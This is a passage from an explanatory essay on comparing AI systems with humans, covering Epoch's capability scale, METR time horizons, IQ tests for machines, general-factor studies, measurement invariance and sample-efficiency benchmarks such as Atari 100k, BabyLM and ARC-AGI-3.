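The lab also put committees of experts at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53. OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81. Average humans are 1.99 units below domain experts, who are 1.99 units below top performers. On a test with a slope of 1 where domain experts would score 50 per cent, average humans would score 12 per cent and top performers 88 per cent. By this measure, a system that has just passed the average human is still far below top performers.

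The evidence behind these distances is thin, because most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers' scores come from the mathematics gold medallist and the best player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. One of the committees' two scores is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other, not a test result.

The distances also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but widen some gaps and narrow others. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary too. Epoch's later index puts GPT-5 at about 150 instead of 2.81, and on either scale, a score twice as high doesn't mean a model is twice as capable.

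The lab left out 8 of the 38 tests, mainly the common-sense ones that had put average humans above experts. It then kept them and filled in missing human scores with guesses. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average humans, so part of the problem was missing data. The other part is that common sense is generally easier than chemistry for people but often not for models, so one number can't describe both.

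A reader of the lab's results objected that AI can't have passed average humans, generalists and experts, since all three groups are still employable. The lab replied that experts had done worse than the leading models on these tests, but that the tests leave out the ambiguity and long projects of real work.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. It pays people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

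METR then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use as their starting point, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the system's chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. If α is 7, β is 1 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same system would succeed on 73 per cent of tasks half that long and 27 per cent of tasks twice that long.

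A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. A system with that horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

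In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

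METR rates tasks by how long they take specialists, so the median human plays no part in its scale. The people it times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. The median adult probably couldn't complete most of the tasks in any amount of time. The scale avoids the floor effect that makes the median useless for integration, because a task that takes a specialist three hours gets the same rating whether one adult in ten or one in ten thousand can do it.

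#### Are hours a unit of ability?

Hours are easy to understand, but they may not measure ability in equal steps. Cotra gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That gain of about seven hours is larger than the entire gain from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But it is only about 1.3 doublings, and going from a horizon of one minute to five hours takes more than eight.

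METR's usual chart uses doublings, which seems more sensible, but doublings aren't equally difficult either. Nguyen and Fithian analysed how 26 AI systems did on 228 tasks and used the data to determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

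The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 per cent of the tasks had no usable measurements, so METR relied on experts' estimates for those. Measurements were scarcest for the hardest tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks (METR 2026). Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individual people typically differ from each other, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any one horizon. The analysis did not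 test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which is a possible source of bias.

METR's scale has also reached a ceiling. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Once models could do nearly all of them, the tasks could barely distinguish one strong model from another. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable until it had longer tasks.

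The tasks are tidier than most real work. They come with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the companies' own figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam's extrapolations use models' scores on Epoch's index instead of METR's direct measurements. That conversion may account for some of the gap, but it is unlikely to account for a factor of 33.

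Some of METR's new tasks call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are getting better at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

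### When the typical performer is the right comparison

For decisions about hiring or public safety, the relevant comparison is still between the AI and whoever would otherwise do the work, even if they are far from the best. For example, a city deciding whether AI should answer emergency calls needs to know how often its own call handlers make dangerous mistakes.

Driving is the clearest case, because the main purpose of the comparison is to find out whether fewer people would be hurt. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas, and reports that its cars have far fewer crashes involving injury.

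The human benchmark here is a mean, and the median would be useless. Suppose that human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and each drives 10,000 miles a year. About 97 per cent of them will have no injury crash in a given year, so the median is zero, which no driverless car could beat. The mean includes the other 3 per cent, who have all the injury crashes.

The mean crash rate for human drivers includes drunk and tired drivers as well as alert ones, so it is a fair standard if driverless cars replace a typical mix of trips. It is too easy a standard if the cars mainly replace sober professional taxi drivers, who may crash less often than average. It may be too hard if the cars mainly take people home from bars who might otherwise drive drunk.

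The typical performer is a worse guide when a few people do much of the valuable work. Imagine a laboratory in which one researcher produces ten useful results a year and nine others produce one each. An AI system that can do the typical researcher's work could replace nine of the ten people, but those nine produce only 9 of the 19 results.

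## Why equal scores do not show equal ability

Employers give job applicants short reasoning tests because people who do well on them tend to do well at other tasks, including ones the employers have not tested. Claims that an AI system has passed the median human often rely on the same inference, from a score on one test to general ability. The inference works for people because their abilities tend to be correlated, but an AI system's abilities may not be correlated in the same way.

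### How a short test predicts other abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests were positively correlated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two such tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarise these correlations with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain many scores. In people, the largest of these, called the general factor, usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores.

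Suppose someone's total on ten tests is at the 84th percentile, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The total then correlates at about 0.67 with an eleventh test of the same kind, so the best guess for the person's result on that test is the 75th percentile. If the tests were unrelated, the first ten results would not help predict the eleventh, and the best guess would be the 50th percentile.

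Many IQ tests include vocabulary questions because people who are quick to work out a word's meaning from context learn more words. Vocabulary is therefore a fair sign of quickness among people who have had similar chances to learn. It is a poor sign when someone grew up in another country, or when the test is so old that some of its words have gone out of use. A language model's training text contains nearly every word in use, many of them thousands of times, so a high vocabulary score shows little about how quickly the model can learn a new word.

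### A program with an average IQ

A small program can get an average score on IQ tests. The one described in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) had about 960 lines of code. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) adds that the program also used a list of 25,143 words and was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

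The program looked for keywords to identify the type of question. "Which" and "number", for example, suggested a number sequence. It then checked whether the sequence followed one of a few common rules, such as adding the same amount each time (7, 10, 13, 16) or multiplying by the same amount (3, 6, 12, 24). It could also find letters that complete one word and begin another. Given "wi" and "nt", it could search its word list for an answer such as "re", which makes "wire" and "rent".

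It could not handle pictures, grids of numbers, codes, compass directions, comparisons such as who is tallest, or questions that ask for the odd one out. On those, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score that guessing would earn on average, such as a quarter of a mark for a question with four options. These were its results:

| Test | The program's IQ |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
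| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The program scored above 100, the human average, on eight of the 12 tests, and its mean score was 96. It did best on tests that emphasised mathematics and patterns and worst on those that required general knowledge and an understanding of language.

The program also needed someone to retype most of the questions in a format it could read, and a small change in wording could make it fail. An applicant who needed that much help would not get credit for an average IQ. But the help does not explain how the program solved the sequences, which are supposed to require reasoning.

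Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that how closely scores on a task correlate with general ability in people does not show how closely they do in machines. Completing a series is one of the tasks that best reflect general ability in people, yet the program could do it with a few rules. Reading distorted letters probably has little to do with people's general ability, but computers of the time did it so badly that websites used it to keep them out.

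### The argument over a score of 100

The program came up again in an online debate about GPT-5. One participant argued that current language models already had general intelligence in the sense people used the term around 2010. The participant said that half of humanity scores below 100 on IQ tests, and that a chart of many such tests no longer showed the latest models scoring below 100 on any of them.

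Another participant replied that in 2003 a program scored higher than half of humanity on some IQ tests but could do nothing else. He added that IQ scores can be invalid even for people, if those people come from a different population than the one used to set the scale. He argued that abilities do not correlate in AI systems as they do in people, so IQ scores for these systems are meaningless.

The first participant answered that accumulated knowledge is a real ability. If older people know more words, they are better at that part of the test, however long they took to learn them. This is a good practical point, because a patient who needs to know whether two drugs are safe together benefits from a correct answer regardless of how quickly the adviser learned pharmacology.

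The 2003 program refutes the rule that anything with an IQ of 100 has general intelligence. It is much weaker evidence against general intelligence in language models, which can also translate, write software and discuss philosophy. Once people have seen models do those things, neither the IQ score nor the 2003 program changes the case for general intelligence much.

### Knowing a lot and learning quickly

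In a separate online discussion, an AI safety researcher argued that knowledge could be a misleading sign of other abilities. He said that current models make up for limited "smartness" with very broad knowledge and rules of thumb that mostly apply to one field, and that they have high crystallised intelligence (learned knowledge) but less fluid intelligence (reasoning about what is new).

He argued that knowledge and quick learning go together in people, because everyone has limited time to learn and limited memory, so someone who knows a great deal must have learned it fairly quickly. AI systems can train for much longer and seem able to memorise far more, so people who judge them by their knowledge tend to overestimate their other abilities.

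Suppose a student learns ten facts an hour and studies for 1,000 hours, while a model learns one fact an hour and studies for 10,000 hours. Both know 10,000 facts and get the same score in an exam. If each then has 100 hours to study a new subject, the student learns 1,000 facts and the model 100. The exam is a good measure of how quickly students learn when they have all studied for about 1,000 hours, but not when they are compared with a model that has studied for ten times as long.

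The researcher also divided fluid intelligence into adapting to a task in the short term and learning over a longer period, which is close to sample efficiency. He thought models were relatively better at adapting in the short term. He still expected AI to automate AI research within years, before it matched people's fluid intelligence.

Other participants raised several objections:

- After pretraining, developers give models practice on problems with answers that a computer can check. One participant argued that this produces strong and genuine fluid intelligence within the subjects practised, but that models fall back to a weaker level outside them. If so, a model has no single level of fluid intelligence.
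- Another thought that pretraining supplies most of the components of intelligence and that later practice teaches models to use them well. He regarded carrying out long plans as a separate ability, which models lack because their training data contains few good examples of it.
- A third offered a simpler explanation. Models do badly at tasks that last for days because they have never practised any. He had taught philosophy to students who had only ever written short essays, and they struggled with long ones too.

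In response to the third objection, the researcher said that people who had done only varied eight-hour projects would probably struggle at first with a year-long one but eventually succeed. His critic agreed that people need only a few examples. In doing so, the critic conceded much of the original argument, because lack of practice can explain why models fail at long tasks but not why people need so much less practice.

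Another participant doubted the difference would matter much in practice. He guessed that almost everything people do at work, including AI research, consists of routine mental steps that need little fluid intelligence. If he is right, a model could do most jobs even if it learned slowly.

Published cognitive profiles suggest that the gap was real and has narrowed. GPT-4 did well on general knowledge but scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very strange in a person. GPT-5 did well on both. Later models did far better on the ARC-AGI puzzles, although training on similar puzzles may explain part of the improvement.

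### Do language models have a general factor?

Researchers can check whether abilities correlate in AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) that together accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in scores. Later studies found one dominant factor.

In the largest of those studies, Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public website and removed those that were too similar to others, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, more than it usually does in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

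Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even higher figure, 90 per cent, for 19 models on five benchmarks. The figure is high partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates, the figure fell to 77 per cent, so improvement over time explains only part of the correlation.

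He also found signs that models are becoming more specialised. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. The second figure comes from only four models, which is too few to establish a decline.

These studies contradict the claim in the online debate that scores are meaningless because AI abilities do not correlate as people's do. A model that does better than other models on one text benchmark will probably do better than them on the next. But the studies compare models only with each other. They do not show that a model and a person with the same score on one test will get the same score on another, as these invented results illustrate:

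| | Vocabulary | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 40 | 40 |
| Person B | 50 | 50 |
| Person C | 60 | 60 |
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 50 | 20 |
| Model C | 60 | 30 |

Vocabulary predicts planning perfectly within each group. But Model B, which has the same vocabulary score as Person B, is worse at planning than any of the three people.

The factor in the real studies may also reflect something other than intelligence. Ilić and Gignac left open whether theirs reflects intelligence or only achievement. Their tests included no spatial problems or picture patterns, and two of their three tests of fluid reasoning were school mathematics. They found no separate factor for fluid intelligence, but those tests could have missed one, so we can't tell from their study whether models have less fluid intelligence than their knowledge suggests.

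### When a test measures the same thing in two groups

Psychologists have a name for what is missing from the invented results. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it with the equation

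X = α + λξ + ε

where X is the score on one part of a test, ξ is the underlying ability, λ is how strongly the score depends on that ability, α is a fixed amount added to everyone's score, and ε is random error. If α or λ differs between people and models, the same score means different things for each.

Suppose the vocabulary test in the invented results measures the ability perfectly. For planning, λ is then 1 in both groups, but α is 0 for people and −30 for models. The results would fit equally well if the planning test were the perfect measure and models scored 30 points too high on vocabulary. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which test is misleading, so they need other evidence about what the models can do.

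Sühr and colleagues take their main example from personality tests, on which people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait being measured, so testers reverse those ratings. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for "I am outgoing" and 2 for "I am reserved", an average of 3. People's averages for the main personality traits run from about 2.9 to 3.7, so the model seems to have a normal human personality even though it gave every statement the same rating.

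Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some were related to behaviour in the opposite direction from the one expected. Both examples show that a human test can fail when a model takes it, but neither concerns ability, and a model could not get an average score on a mathematics test by answering 4 to every question.

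*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that leading reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, matched human accuracy on a test but often relied on shortcuts that its designers had not intended. Suppose a puzzle requires the solver to recolour the largest shape, and the largest shape is always on the left. A solver that recolours whichever shape is on the left would get full marks, but it would fail if the largest shape were somewhere else.

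However, a bad fit between a human test and a model does not prove that the model lacks the ability the test is meant to measure. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that the test may be unsuitable for a computer, in which case researchers should redesign it.

Sühr and colleagues also warn against treating the general factor among models as intelligence, because it may largely reflect how much computing power was used to train them. A total score also depends on how much weight each subject gets, and MMLU has 1,763 questions on law but only 303 on chemistry. If further training raised a model's accuracy in law by 20 percentage points and lowered it in chemistry by 50, the model would answer about 200 more questions correctly, but it would hardly have become more intelligent.

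They conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop AI-specific tests instead. That goes too far for criterion-referenced tests. If a model fills in 1,000 tax returns and an accountant confirms that 990 are correct, the result is evidence of how well the model fills in tax returns, whether or not it has anything like human intelligence. Measurement invariance matters when someone infers from the result that the model could also do the rest of a human tax adviser's work.

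### Easy questions that models get wrong

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for mistakes that a person with the same average score might not make. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four similar versions.

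The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a whole group right, which required answering each of the four versions correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

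Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 counts as a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only 70 per cent of the time. It managed 92 per cent because it got a few questions wrong almost every time and the rest right almost every time.

It would be hard to guess which questions those are. In one group of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got that version wrong on 78 of 108 tries and the other three wrong on 11 of 324. Most teachers who saw a pupil solve three versions would expect the pupil to solve the fourth.

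The results do not show that people are more reliable than models. Four people answered one version of each question, once, and were right 91 per cent of the time, which is below the best models' scores on single tries. Even that figure is inflated, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly. It was 80 per cent before they removed the others. If people's mistakes were random, someone with 91 per cent accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time. The real figure is probably higher, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure it.

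People and models had trouble with different questions, which is stronger evidence that their scores mean different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

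The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may have exaggerated this contrast. The first version of each question had to make at least one of five earlier models fail at least once in four tries, and the other versions had to do the same with a panel of seven. The writers may have needed logic problems that were also tricky for people to make a model fail, while a simple picture of overlapping keys could be enough to make it miscount. Models probably also make fewer mistakes on everyday questions than on questions selected this way, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the writers had finished.

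Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a model can do what a person with the same score would find easy. If a new employee solves hard logic problems, a manager can reasonably trust them to count the boxes in a photograph. The manager would need to test a model's counting separately, and more than once.

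## How learning from little data is measured

Researchers compare how quickly people and models learn by measuring sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. To measure it, they have to record how much data or practice each learner has had as well as its score.

### Curves that cross

A full description of a learner's sample efficiency is a curve that shows its skill after each amount of data. Suppose two learners practise the same kind of problem and take a test at four points along the way:

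| Problems practised | Learner A's score | Learner B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 | 55 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 90 |

Which of two learners is more efficient can depend on the level of skill they have to reach. Suppose learner A needs 10 problems to reach 40 points and learner B needs 100, so A is ten times as efficient at reaching 40. If A then needs 10,000 problems in total to reach 70 points and B needs 1,000, B is ten times as efficient at reaching that higher level.

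Researchers can also give each learner the same amount of data and compare their skill, as *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) does with video games. The ranking can still depend on the amount chosen, since one learner may be ahead after 100 problems and another after 1,000.

The curves also don't show what each learner already knew. Italian speakers usually learn Spanish in fewer hours than Japanese speakers do, because Italian and Spanish share much of their vocabulary. The Italian speakers need less new data but may be no better at learning languages.

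### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone cannot measure intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building knowledge into a system or giving it unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it had.

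The core of his formula is a fraction, calculated for each task on which the system reaches the required level of skill:

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

All three quantities are shares of the information in a solution to the task. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the solution.

- **Prior knowledge** is the share of the solution that the system has before it starts.
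- **Experience** is the share it gets from practice. Only relevant information that is new to the system counts, so a second copy of the same example adds nothing.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that someone could not work out from the best solution to the practice problems. If the test only repeats the practice problems, this is zero, and the system earns no credit for passing.

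Suppose two systems master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both get 0.2 of the solution from practice. The first started with 0.1 of the solution, so its score is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second started with 0.4, so its score is 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 1. Both reach the same skill after the same practice, but the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task because it started with less of the solution.

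The full formula averages such results over different courses of practice and then over many tasks, giving more weight to more valuable skills. Someone therefore has to choose the tasks, the weights and the required level of skill, and changing any of these can change which system scores highest.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly for a person or a language model. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given result, and nobody knows how to list everything a person already knows about a task. Researchers instead try to give people and machines a task that is equally new to both and count how much practice each needs. The formula also leaves out computing power, time and energy, so a system that spends a week on one example can score as well as one that spends a second.

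*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether this is a definition of intelligence. One speaker has always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. The other doubts that efficient skill acquisition covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough reason to measure sample efficiency.

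### Two hours of Atari

The best-known comparison of this kind uses games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a program called DQN on 49 of these games and compared it with a professional games tester. The tester's score for each game was the average of about 20 rounds, played after about two hours of practice.

DQN had far more practice than the human testers. It saw 200 million frames of each game, which *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* converts to about 925 hours of play. Other researchers later introduced Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an AI agent only 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. A step normally lasts four frames and the console shows 60 frames a second, so 100,000 steps take about an hour and 50 minutes. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the human testers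 practiced for roughly as long.

A good score in one game may be 15 points and in another 30,000, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random score is what a program gets by pressing buttons at random. A result of 0 per cent therefore means the system did no better than random play, and 100 per cent means it did as well as the tester.

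In the game Alien, random play earns 227.8 points and the tester earned 7,127.7. *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation* (2022) reports that its agent scored 918.35 after 100,000 steps. Its human-normalised score was (918.35 − 227.8) / (7,127.7 − 227.8), or 10 per cent. These are its results on four games, two of which (Atlantis and Asteroids) are not among the 26 in Atari 100k:

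| Game | Random score | Tester's score | Agent after 100,000 steps | Agent after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 918 (10%) | 2,057 (27%) |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 483 (50%) | 537 (61%) |
| Atlantis | 12,850 | 29,028 | 32,269 (120%) | 83,678 (438%) |
| Asteroids | 719 | 47,389 | 606 (−0.2%) | 1,432 (1.5%) |

After two hours, the agent was already better than the tester at Atlantis but slightly worse than random play at Asteroids. Ten times as much practice raised its score in the median game of the 26 from 31 to 61 per cent. "Median" here refers to the game in the middle of the agent's results, not to a median human, and the human score in every game comes from a professional tester.

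The tester's strengths and weaknesses affect all the results. In Pong the maximum score is 21, which counts as 118 per cent because the tester scored 14.6. In Boxing the maximum is 100 and the tester scored 12.1, so a perfect agent would get 833 per cent. If the tester had scored twice as far above random play at Boxing, every agent's result would be half as high. A few games like Boxing can greatly raise an agent's mean score across games, so researchers usually report the median too.

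A professional tester has also played many other games and knows that balls bounce and that falling off a ledge is usually bad. Most agents start from random settings and have to learn even that a moving patch of colour is an object. But their designers have often adjusted the learning method after seeing how earlier versions did on the same games, and this tuning doesn't count towards the two hours. An agent can also train on its recorded two hours many times.

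Before an agent's 100,000 counted steps, some researchers let it explore the game for much longer without seeing the score. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* lists several such experiments. Those agents learned from two hours of data only if the earlier exploration counts as prior knowledge rather than as data.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* introduced EfficientZero, which learns to predict what will happen in a game and uses the predictions to plan its moves. In 2021 it became the first agent to beat the tester on both measures, with a mean of about 190 per cent and a median slightly above 100. Later agents have scored higher, but the human scores used for comparison have hardly changed. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses those from 2015 as fixed reference values.

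AI passed the Atari 100k test of sample efficiency years ago, at least when compared with one professional. An agent that learns Pong quickly still has to learn Boxing from scratch, and the benchmark doesn't test whether learning the first game helps with the second.

### A child's worth of words

Language models are the usual example of poor sample efficiency. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that developers typically train large language models on trillions of words. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on much less. The "Strict" track allows fewer than 100 million words, and the "Strict-Small" track fewer than 10 million. One trillion words is 10,000 times the Strict limit.

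*AI Learning Efficiency*, an opinion piece on a Wellesley College website, sets an upper limit of about 105 million on the number of words a child could hear in four years, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The writer considers this absurdly high and thinks the real figure is at least 10 or 100 times lower.

The organisers of BabyLM used estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At those rates, a child has heard 10 million words by an age between about one and a half and five, and 24 to 84 million by age 12. The Strict track is therefore closer to what a child hears by the start of adolescence than to what a toddler has heard. The range also shows how much the human figure depends on which families researchers record.

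One of the main tests, BLiMP, gives a model pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model gets a point if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Other tests measure whether a model can understand sentences, for example by having it judge whether one follows from another.

The first round drew more than 30 entries. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entries did better than models trained on trillions of words. The winners used a modified version of BERT, an older type of language model that learns by filling in missing words. Many other teams tried training their models on easy text before harder text, but this mostly didn't help.

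In the second round, held in 2024, the best of the 31 entries was trained both to fill in missing words and to predict the next word. Entries that used more computing power tended to do better, which suggests that using more of it on the same text can partly make up for a shortage of text. One track let models learn from images as well as words, but no entry in it beat the organisers' own baseline models. Later rounds added a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, and another for several languages.

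The results are evidence against the claim in *AI Learning Efficiency* that the methods behind language models are fundamentally incompatible with learning language from only millions of words. The winning entries used the same basic design as the large models and learned a good deal of English grammar from 100 million words or fewer. But they could not hold a conversation, which most four-year-olds can do, and they knew very little about the world. A high BLiMP score shows that a model learned grammar efficiently, but grammar is only part of a language.

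The word counts leave out some of the data that children and models learn from. Children also see, touch and talk to the people whose words they hear, and get corrections and answers to their questions. In the early rounds, models could read their whole text many times, but in 2025 the organisers limited most entries to ten readings. For some of the tests of understanding, models also train on extra examples that don't count towards the word limit.

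Prior knowledge is harder to compare. A BabyLM entry starts with random settings and a learning method that engineers designed, often using what they learned from larger models, while a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution. *AI Learning Efficiency* argues that evolution probably provides an ability to learn rather than stored language, because genes don't differ according to the language a child will speak. It adds that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, while even a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needs about 12 gigabytes.

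The human scores on BLiMP come from adult crowd workers, who chose the better sentence in each pair. Individual workers agreed with the answer key 88.6 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of 20 workers agreed with it 96.4 per cent of the time. The second figure is a group's score, like the pooled score on ARC-AGI-1. Because the workers were adults, BabyLM compares models with children on the amount of data but with adults on skill.

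### ARC-AGI-3 and the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closest to Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently people and machines learn something new to both. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

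The data in this test are the player's moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the test, every move that affects the game counts, whether the player makes it to explore or to win. Thinking between moves is free. The score for a level is

(human moves / AI moves)²

If the human figure is 10 moves, an AI system scores 25 per cent if it takes 20 moves and 1 per cent if it takes 100. Squaring the ratio lowers the scores of systems that try everything until something works. A system that needs fewer moves than the human figure can score up to 115 per cent for the level, which can offset a slightly inefficient level elsewhere in the game.

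Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth and add up to 15. Suppose a system matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth, which earns a quarter of that level's credit, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 per cent.

#### Whose moves set the standard

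About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. At first, the second-best player's result on each level set the human standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the standard depend partly on luck, since one early choice could decide whether a player had any chance of finishing in the fewest moves. The median player's result now sets the standard. If an even number of people complete a level, the slower of the two middle players is used, so with four people it is the third-fastest.

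But this is the median only among people who completed the level. In a game called sp80, 2 of the 12 players finished all six levels, and the slower of those two sets the standard for the last level. The median player among all 12 finished two levels, which would earn at most 3 of the 21 available points, or 14 per cent.

That game is one of the hardest for people, but people often failed other games too. ARC Prize's published results cover 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and people solved the whole game in 145 of them, or 42 per cent. In 15 of the 25 games, most players failed. The hidden games used to rank AI systems are harder. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, as with the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2.

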